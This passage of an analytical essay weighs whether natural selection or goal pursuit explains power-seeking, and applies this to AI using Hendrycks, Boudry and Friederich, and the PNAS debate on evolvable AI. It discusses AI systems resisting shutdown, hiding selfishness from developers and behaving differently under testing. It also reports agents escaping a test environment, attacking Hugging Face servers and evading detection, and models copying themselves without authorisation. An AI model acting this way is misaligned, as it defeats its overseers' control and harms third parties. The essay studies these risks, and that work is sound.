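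On Neander's view, selection can explain more about an individual, provided that later individuals inherit what helped earlier ones survive. An oak clearly meets this condition. A company meets it to the extent that it copied its practices from companies that lasted, and much less if its founder invented them. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that markets could favour profitable firms even if firms acted at random. His argument doesn't depend on inheritance, only on markets filtering out unprofitable firms.

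The two kinds of selection have different implications for AI. If selection among companies only filters them, as a reading test filters children, then something else made the companies seek power, just as teachers taught the children to read. Children who never took the test may have had the same teachers. Likewise, the fact that AI systems never went through the filter is no evidence about whether they seek power. Inferring that they won't requires assuming that selection created the drive, as cumulative selection can. That assumption is plausible for the appetites of animals but much less secure for firms and states.

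### From organisms to AI systems

Most people who make this inference do have animal appetites in mind. LeCun and Zador argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate history, where intelligence helped individuals rise in their group and reproduce. They compare intelligence to horns, an adaptation that does not itself create a desire to rule. In their view, AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct, which means their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

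LeCun and Zador support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, a 2026 Human Progress essay by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, quotes a human example from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker writes that no law turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors", and that women are an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without this defect.

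Boudry adds in a footnote that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let others meddle with their goals. The same is true of elephants. These examples are good evidence that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate one's own kind, but power-seeking also includes keeping resources and staying alive. Because women and elephants are products of natural selection, they show that it does not always lead to dominance, but they can't show what happens without it.

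In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) is more specific about what replaces natural selection. His principle is that "what selects determines what survives; what survives determines what exists". He explains that in biology, whole organisms live or die. Every ancestor of a living animal survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation underlies everything else the animal does. AI developers instead keep the parameters, designs and training data that perform tasks well, and they don't reward a system for lasting. Drexler expects this to produce "responsive agency", or intelligence that acts when someone gives it a task or a role.

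Drexler also questions whether there is an individual to preserve. Many copies of a deployed system can share what each one learns, so the knowledge persists even though no particular copy does. A single product may use dozens of models, each only briefly. Drexler points out that instrumental convergence applies to systems that act on final goals, and that people often extend it to any system intelligent enough to reason about such goals.

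Boudry's essay explains why this condition is easy to forget. Evolution gave animals goals, such as food, safety and status, that tended to lead to reproduction in their ancestors' environments, and an animal has to stay alive to pursue almost any of them. Until recently, people knew no other agents with goals, so they expect machines to have the same kind. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry distinguishes two meanings of "want". Evolved creatures have non-negotiable drives that persist across situations, whereas a program has narrow targets that depend on context.

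His example is a chess program that "wants" to win but will not resist being switched off just before checkmate, even though that stops it from winning. The example is correct and shows that having a target is not enough to make a system defend itself. But an ordinary chess program represents only the positions of the pieces, so it has no information about the computer it runs on or the plug that powers it. Omohundro's imaginary chess robot does have this information, and systems that manage computers on a user's behalf have at least some of it.

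### The argument from self-maintenance

Heylighen argues that organisms, unlike other objects, constantly rebuild their own components and die if they stop. They therefore need a supply of food and energy, and natural selection eliminated lineages that were bad at securing one. Competition for limited supplies then favoured animals that took as much as they could and kept others away. Heylighen traces human struggles for wealth and status, including the wars and poisonings of would-be emperors, to this history.

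An AI system makes something other than itself, such as an answer, and it gets its goals from users. If the power supply failed, Heylighen writes, the system would stop without trying to restore it. He does think AI systems face selection, but for usefulness. On this account, developers should expect submissive systems that flatter their users, and the danger is that a chatbot will confirm someone's delusions. Boudry and his co-author Simon Friederich similarly compare AI development to the domestication of animals.

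Heylighen also argues directly against instrumental convergence, a thesis that LeCun and Zador's article does not discuss. He argues that no agent can work through every possible plan and pick the one that best serves a single goal. Even in chess, a player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world offers far more possibilities. Intelligence therefore depends on many rough values that mark some options as relevant and exclude the rest. Language models acquire such values from human writing. Heylighen says that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never propose human flesh as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He adds that an agent trying to remove every obstacle to paperclip production would have to plan for an endless list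 of them, including termites, sunspots and burrowing rodents.

This is a good argument against a perfect maximiser, but power-seeking does not require one. Chess programs beat every human player without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences. An agent could likewise notice that someone is about to switch it off without listing what else might go wrong. Limited foresight may even make general resources more attractive. People save partly because they cannot foresee every bill, and money will cover most of them.

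The claim about plausible steps also depends on what human writing contains. Heylighen expects a model's training texts to make unethical actions improbable, since authors usually write what their readers find acceptable. Drexler finds many examples in the same texts of people who value their survival and pursue power, and thinks a model can reproduce these patterns when the context calls for them. Boudry agrees that models can imitate human manipulation and considers this reason enough not to give today's agents access to one's email and bank account. Drexler's description of the texts is more complete, because novels, histories and business manuals condemn some ways of gaining power and recommend others. A model that follows plausible human steps will therefore sometimes seek power in the recommended ways.

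### The filter also acts on goals

Selection filters entities by their goals as well as their behaviour. Entities that sought power may have lasted longer, but the lineages, firms and states that lasted also mostly pursued ends compatible with lasting, unlike the imaginary charity that closed after eradicating a disease. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today. The Republic of Texas gave up its independence in 1845 to join the United States, as most of its voters wanted.

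A list of long-lived institutions therefore consists mostly of those whose aims included surviving, or at least did not conflict with it. Such institutions would, unsurprisingly, tend to accumulate resources.

Instrumental convergence is a claim about a very wide range of goals, including Bostrom's example of counting grains of sand. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20% of possible goals are compatible with survival, that every agent with one of these goals seeks power, and that only these agents survive. The share of all agents that seek power could then be as low as 20%, if none of the others do, or as high as 100%, if they all do. Adding more survivors would not narrow that range, because none of them has any of the other goals.

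Adding the failures to the evidence would help somewhat, since they included celibate sects and states that chose to merge with a neighbour. But even a complete record of every organism, firm and state that ever existed would cover only the goals that evolution and human beings happened to produce, which leaves out goals such as caring only about sand.

Defenders of convergence can accept all of this. Their thesis concerns agents that could still advance their goals later, so they do not expect the charity to outlive its purpose. The filtered record leaves their thesis untested over most goals but does not refute it. They can also point out that nobody will choose an AI system's goals at random. Companies want systems that run a warehouse or increase sales for years at a time, and these aims are closer to those of the surviving firms than to counting sand. If developers succeed in giving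 a system such an aim, the record of long-lived firms becomes somewhat more relevant to it, although the system would still lack the firms' history.

### Taking away one cause

Natural selection may be sufficient to produce power-seeking without being necessary for it. A burst pipe can flood a cellar, for example, but rain can flood it too. If LeCun and Zador are right about where animal drives come from, AI systems lack one cause of power-seeking. Whether they will seek power depends on whether another cause is present.

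Evolved organisms provide little evidence about whether pursuing goals leads to power-seeking, because they have all been subject to selection, which could also cause it. Suppose that selection alone would lead 90% of entities to seek power and that pursuing goals alone would independently lead 50% to do so. Among entities subject to both, 95% would seek power, since only 5% would escape both causes. If pursuing goals had no such effect, the figure would be 90%. In a sample of twenty evolved entities, this is the difference between about 19 power-seekers and 18, which is too small to notice. Among systems that never faced selection, 50% would seek power if pursuing goals had this effect, and none would if it did not.

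People sometimes gather resources in ways that evolution did not directly prepare them for. They pay into pension funds because they expect to grow old and need something to live on, not because their ancestors had an instinct to do so. The fear of hunger behind this is certainly inherited, so the example does not show that goals can arise without evolution. It does show that an agent with a goal can reason its way to accumulating resources by a route that selection never specifically favoured.

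Readers of the Human Progress newsletter argued over a purer case. One imagined an intelligent drone instructed to find a target and blow itself up, and said it would have no instinct for self-preservation unless somebody programmed it in. Another replied that the drone does preserve itself until it reaches the target, because it can't complete its mission if it explodes on the way. Both are right, since a drone that plans would have a reason to avoid gunfire even if selection had not given it a survival instinct, and that reason would disappear at the target. Until then, staying intact is part of its task, as it is for Russell's coffee robot, and does not yet amount to power-seeking.

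The reply that causes other than selection could produce power-seeking shows only that power-seeking remains possible. If selection fully accounts for the powerful organisms, they stop being evidence for instrumental convergence, and anyone who still expects AI systems to seek power has to give another reason. LeCun and Zador go further and claim that an AI wouldn't want to take over the world.

Drexler calls the drives of organisms foundational and contrasts them with "contingent agency", which can come from reinforcement learning, from imitating people, from designs that maintain a goal over time, or from economic pressure. He thinks developers and governments can deal with these risks because the risks depend on particular choices. His disagreement with Omohundro and Bostrom is narrower than his title suggests, because he accepts that systems without an evolutionary past could seek power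 and disputes only that greater capability makes this the default.

A commenter on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* thought recent events had already shown such causes at work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commenter called this functional self-preservation, but agents pursuing their assigned task might have done the same things without any concern for their own survival. Either way, the agents exceeded the limits people had set for them, and they had no history of natural selection that could explain this.

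The absence of natural selection would rule out power-seeking only if nothing else produced sufficiently persistent goals. Boudry comes close to asserting this in his essay for Human Progress. He expects a robust drive for self-preservation only under specific conditions, and he describes two, which are machines competing without supervision and AI systems escaping and replicating in the wild. This conflicts with Soares's argument about long tasks, in which he predicts that training for persistence will produce goals that outlast a single instruction.

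Boudry advises developers to give systems goals that apply only while the systems are running, and to add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the reward to zero. The advice is sensible, but it works only if a system trained under the rule also follows it in situations that the training did not include. If it doesn't, the developer could accidentally create a system with persistent goals, even though no system ever had to compete for survival.

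## The case that AI systems will face selection too

Some people accept that selection explains why organisms, firms and states gather power, and expect it to act on AI systems too. This weakens the survivorship objection, because past survivors are a good guide to what will survive the same kind of selection in future. If AI systems face similar competition, the ones that last may also come to gather power, whatever the first models were like.

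In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day dominate the world, and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to us. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued for a modern version of this idea in 2023. Boudry and Simon Friederich set out his argument and reply to it in *The Selfish Machine*.

### Hendrycks's argument

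Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Natural selection occurs in any population that has variation (its members differ), differential fitness (some kinds of members leave more successors than others) and heredity (successors resemble their predecessors). The conditions do not require genes, so they can apply to languages and computer programs as well as animals.

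Hendrycks thinks AI development meets all three conditions for selection. Companies adapt AI agents to many different jobs, so the agents vary. New agents resemble old ones because developers modify existing models or, when they train one from scratch, reuse designs and data that worked before. People also copy and imitate some agents far more than others, so an agent can be fit without copying itself. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. After users abandoned Internet Explorer, Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread to a rival's browser.

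Hendrycks then argues that selection tends to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent has every option the first has, plus some profitable illegal ones. He expects it to do better on the whole, and expects competitors to copy it. A company will also hesitate to switch off a system that its daily operations depend on, so such systems will tend to stay in use. An agent that gains influence can do more for its owner, which encourages wider adoption. Competition also pushes companies to save money by checking their agents' work less often.

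Hendrycks also considers whether selection might favour cooperation with people instead. Vampire bats share blood with group members that failed to feed, and may be fed in return later. But he expects AI systems that are far more capable than people to gain little from exchanging favours with them. Evolution also favours helping relatives, but AI systems are not related to people. He thinks a careful developer can't solve the problem alone, because less careful developers will build agents that outcompete the careful developer's agents.

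The claim that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions is easy to accept, because the conditions are so undemanding. However, they do not determine which traits will spread. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*W*

Here *z* is how much of the trait a member has, *w* is the number of successors it leaves, *W* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between the member and its successors. The first term measures selection, and the second measures changes during inheritance, including any that a developer makes on purpose.

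Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of AI systems resist being switched off, and that these leave an average of 1.5 successors each while the others leave one. The first term is then about 0.073, and if successors inherit the trait unchanged, the share of resisters rises to about 27%. But if developers' retraining removes the trait from a third of the resisters' successors, the second term is about −0.091 and the share falls to about 18%. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, but the trait spreads only if retraining removes it from less than about 27% of the resisters' successors.

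### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet the conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued in 2009 that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how accurately members of a population reproduce, whether they have specialised reproductive cells, whether small changes in a member make only small differences to its fitness, and how far its success depends on its own features instead of luck. An empire can outgrow its rivals without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating, so both are marginal cases in this framework.

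AI development is also far from a typical case of natural selection. Animals mostly inherit their traits from one or two parents, but AI developers borrow ideas from many competitors at once. Developers also make large, planned changes, whereas biological evolution mostly works through small variations.

Boudry and Friederich give most weight to how far intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers partly understand what a change to a model will do, and people decide which models to train, release and withdraw. GPT-5 did not come from competition among slightly different copies that GPT-4 made of itself. Boudry and Friederich therefore classify today's AI systems as domesticated. Biologists usually judge domestication by who controls reproduction, so many regard house cats as only partly domesticated because most cats choose their own mates.

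Hendrycks acknowledges the distinction between blind selection and breeding, but says in an appendix that it has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold. But they object that Hendrycks argues AI systems will undergo natural selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, then predicts selfishness from what happens under blind selection.

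Dogs meet all three conditions for selection, since they vary, they inherit their temperaments, and some leave more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Developers who discard deceptive or power-hungry models would exert the same kind of pressure.

This is a strong objection to the claim that selection generally produces selfishness, but how reassuring it is depends on which traits the breeders select for. People bred some dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich point out that if an army kept whichever AI systems were most lethal, those systems would be domesticated in the technical sense and still very dangerous. They warn readers not to equate "domesticated" with "safe". Breeders could also select for power-seeking. An investment firm might keep whichever agent accumulated the most money, and so breed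 for acquisitiveness even though it fully controlled which agents it copied.

A model that understands how people choose between models might also hide its selfishness to avoid being discarded. Boudry and Friederich reply that a model would already have to be selfish to have this motive, so hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They add that a Darwinian explanation would require each generation to become slightly more selfish without developers noticing and responding. Their first point is correct, but the original selfish motive could come from training, as Soares expects, and selection would then only have to preserve it.

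### Competition and safety

Hendrycks believes competition has already made AI less safe. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Companies have since moved to deep learning, which is more capable but much harder to understand.

Boudry and Friederich respond by pointing to aviation and nuclear power, two other risky technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous and governments regulate the industry. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. Critics of nuclear power predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards, but nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than most other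 sources, even counting its accidents.

These examples show that competition does not always make a technology more dangerous, but two chosen cases can't show how often it does. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a later essay by Boudry, gives the opposite example of tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible. A plane crash is sudden and public and kills the airline's own customers, whereas lung cancer appears decades after a person starts smoking. Competition is more likely to make AI safe if buyers can see the harm and suffer from it themselves. But a company may benefit from an agent that gathers more access than it needs, while other people bear most of the risk.

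Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. A reactor has well-understood ways of failing, such as losing its coolant, but a general-purpose AI system could go wrong in many unrelated ways. They argue that a system with many uses will also face many kinds of tests, so people will select it for many kinds of safety.

### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In the abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios,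 in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. These correspond closely to domesticated and feral selection.

They say that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One of their examples is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, followed by parasites that exploited other parasites. Tierra is useful evidence because a researcher can, in principle, record every program that ran, including the failures. It shows that software can evolve to take resources from its neighbours without reasoning. But its programs could copy themselves from the start, so it does not show how an AI system would escape human control.

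Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some current research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, which involve fixing software bugs and solving programming problems. An agent leaves descendants mainly by scoring well on these tests, so he considers it domesticated.

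Both sides think the debate about AI risk focuses too much on whether AI will reach human-level intelligence, as Boudry notes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). They disagree about whether people can keep control of something while breeding it for intelligence. Farmers mostly bred animals for traits that did not affect how easily people could control them. But according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect people to select AI systems for cognitive ability, which they say makes the systems better at deceiving people and escaping.

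Boudry answers that chess computers have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. Like his example of the chess program that won't resist being switched off, this is weak evidence about agents that administer computers, but it does show that skill can improve without a wish to escape. An AI system would need both the ability to escape and something that led it to use that ability, and selecting for intelligence directly produces only the ability.

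Another dispute concerns who the breeders are. Anyone can modify and copy an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its learned parameters. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that with so many users, hobbyists and competitors making choices, the result looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry notes that thousands of independent breeders produced the medieval varieties of crops and dogs, and he thinks that many breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in one direction. He is right if the breeders want different things, but if nearly all of them want agents that earn more money, their separate choices will push AI systems in the same direction.

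### Selecting on outward behaviour

Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary for PNAS, which published it in July 2026 with a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), whose paper it discussed. Their *Reply to Boudry* argues that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour. Such testing may miss rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders selected dogs by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

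He is right about the history, but AI is deployed on a different scale. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will do something disastrous about ten times a day. A breeder who misjudges a dog's temperament may get a few vicious puppies, but a developer can give millions of people the same faulty model. Unlike a dog, an AI system that understands its own situation might also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

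*The Selfish Machine* gives a biological example of the same danger. Breeders of potatoes and other crops sometimes produced poisonous plants by accidentally reactivating a dormant gene. They controlled the plants' reproduction completely, but they could not see what they were selecting along with the traits they wanted.

In the invented example above, retraining reduced resistance to shutdown only because developers could remove it from a third of the successors that would have had it. If they had recognised and removed it in only a fifth, the share of systems that resist shutdown would have risen to about 22%, even though people still chose which systems to copy.

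Predictions about selection on AI therefore depend on who controls reproduction and which traits their choices actually favour. The table applies this to the main cases in the dispute.

| Case | Who or what decides which variants multiply | Traits favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Companion dogs | Breeders | Obedience, low aggression towards people |
| Fighting dogs | Breeders | Aggression |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Automated tests that people chose | Skill at coding tasks |
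| AI systems for military attack | Military developers | Lethality, accuracy |
| Tierra | Competition inside a sealed simulation | Fast copying, exploiting other programs |
| Escaped AI systems that copy themselves | Competition and attempts at removal | Evading removal, obtaining computing power |

### Copying without permission

Müller and colleagues say that AI systems have already begun to copy themselves. In their reply, they cite one preprint as evidence that AI systems have replicated without explicit prompting, and another as evidence that models have made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they ran on. They add that this ability allows a transition to the ecosystem scenario, even though evolution did not produce it.

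Feral selection requires more than the ability to copy oneself. The copies also have to survive, differ from one another in ways that their own copies inherit, and multiply at different rates because of those differences. If an engineer deletes every copy the next morning, the copies cannot evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators ask whether a system can "become a lineage". Regulators would check whether the system can create new instances on its own, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in its successors, whether it can produce variation, whether anything selects among the variants, and whether it can access outside resources such as cloud computers.

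These criteria can be applied to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The commenter who saw self-preservation in the attack also says that OpenAI's agents moved their control servers between public services over a weekend and set up a swarm of short-lived sandboxes to avoid detection, which the commenter describes as a replication strategy. If this description is accurate, the agents had some of the abilities a feral system would need. But the commenter describes a single operation by many agents. To show selection, we would need evidence that some variants left more successors than others because of traits the successors inherited.

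If AI systems started reproducing on their own, attempts to remove them could favour the most evasive ones, even if none of them wanted to survive. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. Suppose 990 of 1,000 escaped copies are easy to find and 10 are evasive, and each sweep removes 99% of the easy ones and half of the evasive ones. After one sweep, evasive copies make up about a third of the survivors. If the population grows back to its former size in the same proportions, a second sweep raises their share to about 96%.

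Boudry agrees that feral AI would be hard to eradicate and thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. But he does not expect feral AI to destroy civilisation, because defenders have contained computer viruses for decades and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

The evidence from parasites is also subject to survivorship bias. A parasite that kills off its only host usually dies out too, so the parasites alive today are mostly those that did not. We can learn little from them about how dangerous a new parasite would be to its first hosts. The history of computer viruses is better evidence because security researchers also have records of many that failed, but those viruses could not plan or write new attacks themselves.

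Another reader of Boudry's essays pointed out that feral dogs, unlike wolves, descend from animals that people bred to be friendly, and many still wag their tails and lick people. The first feral AI systems would likewise start with whatever dispositions their developers had trained into them. Evidence from wild animals would become relevant only once selection has had time to change those dispositions.

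The time this would take is very uncertain. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry says that a desire for self-preservation could arise from thousands of generations of blind selection, but in *What Does AI Want?* he mentions millions of rounds. At one generation an hour, a thousand generations would take six weeks and a million would take 114 years. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become much shorter than an hour. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that a language model could work out which functions it needed to survive, then find the code and add it to itself, without waiting for a lucky mutation. This would be faster, but it would involve instrumental reasoning, so selection would no longer be the whole explanation.

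The dispute over timing also explains a disagreement about the phrase "Wuhan moment", which Müller and colleagues use. Boudry objects that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had been under selection in wild animals for a very long time, while AI systems have always been under human control. Müller and colleagues reply that they meant that people knew how new animal diseases could reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. They want similar action on AI before anyone can show that the danger is close.

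### What users and developers choose

As long as people control which AI systems multiply, the traits that spread depend on what people choose. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, quoted by Boudry, warn that developers may select for docility but later users may select for something else. Online platforms may prefer systems that keep people engaged or get past content filters, attackers want systems that attack well, and markets can reward a fast release over a safe one.

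Boudry thinks companies, regulators and customers mostly want obedient and helpful systems, even to the point of being sycophantic and annoyingly cautious. He says AI companies respond to apparent deception by retraining their models. He also cites the writer Will Rinehart, who reports that newer models score better on alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. This is the most direct evidence either side offers about the direction of selection. It suggests that developers are selecting against bad behaviour they can detect, but a model could also score better by hiding that behaviour more effectively.

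On either account, selection favours systems that please their users and complete their tasks. It could also favour systems that acquire resources, if agents with more money or wider access to a company's computers produce better results for their owners. Openly resisting those owners would be a disadvantage, since few customers would keep a product that resisted being switched off. Selection by users therefore seems more likely to produce systems that gather power for their owners than systems that use it against them. Hendrycks's example of a system that a company cannot easily do without is the hardest to place in either group. Such a system could stay in use for years without resisting anyone, because switching it off would stop the company's work.

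Researchers could test these predictions by comparing models that last with models that fail. They could measure how readily each new model acquires unnecessary access or resists correction, and then see which models people still use two years later. This would miss part of the selection, because developers discard many versions before release. A full comparison would also need the developers' records of those versions.

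## Organisms: whether accumulating resources is what survives

People who explain power-seeking by goals and people who explain it by selection mostly agree that surviving organisms accumulate resources. Biologists have argued for a century about whether this is true. They can also compare the fossils of many extinct animals with those of the survivors, which is evidence that writers on AI rarely use.

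No single quantity measures power-seeking in organisms. Researchers have mostly studied body size and energy use, which they can measure or estimate from fossils. Neither is quite the same as gathering more resources than an immediate task requires, but a large body is at least a store of material that other organisms could have used.

### Competition for energy

The biophysicist Alfred Lotka made the classic argument for accumulation in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922). He proposed that organisms compete above all for available energy, so selection favours those best at capturing it and using it to preserve their kind. If some energy is going unused, organisms that can tap it will multiply, increasing the total flow of energy through living things. The ecologist Charles Hall, quoted in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*, adds that an organism can use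 energy for whatever it happens to need. This is close to Bostrom's reason for expecting agents with different goals to want the same resources.

Bettencourt writes in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* that Lotka's idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. But those laws guarantee only that organisms need energy. Lotka's conclusion also requires a surplus of energy that no organism is using yet, as Lotka himself noted. Where the supply is limited, he wrote, the advantage goes to the organism that uses its energy most economically.

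The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the idea as a law. *Energy and Evolution* (1976) argued that natural selection maximises "expansive energy", the energy an organism has left for growth and reproduction after maintaining itself. Other resources matter because they help the organism get more energy. For example, a desert plant has more sunlight than it can use, so it competes for water, which lets it use more of the sunlight.

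Van Valen also identified limits to the law. Two rivals that interfere with each other can both end up with less energy than they had at first, because either would lose still more by stopping alone. Similarly, each tree in a forest builds a tall trunk to get above its neighbours, although a forest of short trees would catch about as much sunlight. Van Valen also thought that over long periods, avoiding extinction matters more than maximising energy.

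Biologists disagree about whether organisms that capture more energy have a lasting advantage. Brown, Hall and Sibly (2018), in *Equal fitness paradigm explained by a trade-off*, argue that species of very different sizes are about equally fit because small organisms live shorter lives but produce new tissue faster, so large and small species pass on roughly the same energy per gram to the next generation. Vermeij, Grosberg and Roopnarine (2025), in *Energetics and evolutionary fitness*, reply that this holds only where the energy supply is locally constant. They say the fossil record shows that living space and access to energy increased over time, as selection favoured traits that gave organisms as much power as their circumstances allowed.

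The dispute is largely about how often Lotka's condition holds. Organisms that capture more energy can spread without displacing others if life keeps finding new sources of it, but if the supply is fixed, there are many equally good ways to live on a share of it.

Even if Vermeij and colleagues are right, their claim is about power in the physicist's sense of energy per unit of time. A hummingbird uses energy very quickly but stores so little that it often lowers its body temperature at night to avoid starving. High energy use therefore does not show that an organism is accumulating resources.

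### How giants can appear without a drive to grow

The best-known evidence for accumulation is that the largest animals have become much larger over time. In *Cope's Rule In The Evolution Of Marine Animals*, Heim, Knope and colleagues (2015) tested the proposal that lineages evolve towards larger bodies, using the sizes of 17,208 genera from the past 542 million years. They relied heavily on illustrations in a reference work on fossil invertebrates. The data cover nearly 75% of the marine genera in the fossil record, according to Stanford University (2015). Average body volume rose by a factor of 150 and the maximum by a factor of more than 100,000, while the minimum fell by a factor of less than 10.

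The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had warned against reading such figures as evidence of a drive. In *Full House* (1996), he described a drunkard who staggers at random along a pavement with a wall on one side and a gutter on the other. He always ends up in the gutter, because the wall blocks him on the other side. Gould argued that life likewise began near a lower limit of size and complexity and had room to spread only upwards, so a few lineages would become very large or complex even if increases and decreases were equally likely.

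A random walk shows how this works. Suppose 1,024 lineages start at the smallest size at which an organism can live. In each period, half of the lineages at each size double in size and the rest shrink by half, or stay the same size if they are already at the minimum.

| Doublings above the minimum size | Lineages at the start | After 4 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 384 | 252 |
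| 1–2 | 0 | 512 | 420 |
| 3–4 | 0 | 128 | 240 |
| 5–6 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 7–8 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 9–10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

After ten periods, the average lineage is about two doublings above the minimum, and the largest is 1,024 times its original size, but the minimum is still the most common size. The largest lineage grew in every period and the second largest in nine out of ten, so anyone who studied only these two would think something was driving them to grow. No lineage in the model dies out or gains anything from being large, so the prominence filter is enough to create this impression without any survivorship bias.

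Heim and colleagues found that neutral drift from a small starting size could not fully explain their data on marine animals. But they also rejected the idea that larger individuals had generally outcompeted smaller ones within populations. Most of the increase in size came from some classes of animals branching into more genera than others.

If one class contains animals of size 1 and another contains animals of size 100, and the second goes from 10% of all genera to 50%, the average size rises from 10.9 to 50.5, although no lineage has become larger. Like the entrance test in Sober's classroom, this changes which members are in the group without changing any of them. The large-bodied class may have branched more because its members were large, or because of something else they shared, such as how they breathed or moved.

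The data also undercount small animals, even in one of the most complete surveys of animal size. *Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small* points out that this survey, by Heim and colleagues, could not include many meiofaunal groups, the tiny animals that live between grains of sand.

Studies of particular groups disagree about whether lineages tend to grow larger, a pattern known as Cope's rule. According to *Body Size Evolution in Extant Oryzomyini Rodents*, the palaeontologist John Alroy found that fossil North American mammal species were on average 9% larger than their ancestors. At that rate, size would double in about eight ancestor-to-descendant steps. Because it compares each species with its ancestor, this finding is much better evidence of a drive towards large size than a list of giants. *Turtle body size evolution is determined by lineage‐specific specializations* found no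 such trend in turtles and describes such trends as rare among vertebrates, with mammals and pterosaurs as exceptions. *Environmental drivers of body size evolution in crocodile-line archosaurs* found that a steady trend explained the sizes of crocodiles and their extinct relatives no better than a random walk. *Ecological determinants of Cope's rule and its inverse* notes the suggestion that the rule could be an artefact of selective perception.

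### Surviving on less

Most organisms are microbes, and their success is hard to reconcile with the claim that survivors must be large. By weight, however, most life is plants. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, bacteria about 70 billion and animals about 2 billion. Trees, which compete fiercely for light, account for much of the plant total. The typical survivor therefore looks tiny if we count individuals, but not if we weigh them.

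A growing colony of bacteria can consume everything within reach, so their small size doesn't show that they leave resources alone. But some very successful bacteria have specialised in needing little. *Pelagibacter*, which belongs to one of the most abundant groups of organisms in the sea, has a genome of about 1.3 million base pairs, compared with about 4.6 million in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. A common explanation is that nutrients are scarce in the open ocean, so cells that use fewer of them to copy and maintain DNA do better. Lotka expected economical organisms to have the advantage under this kind of scarcity.

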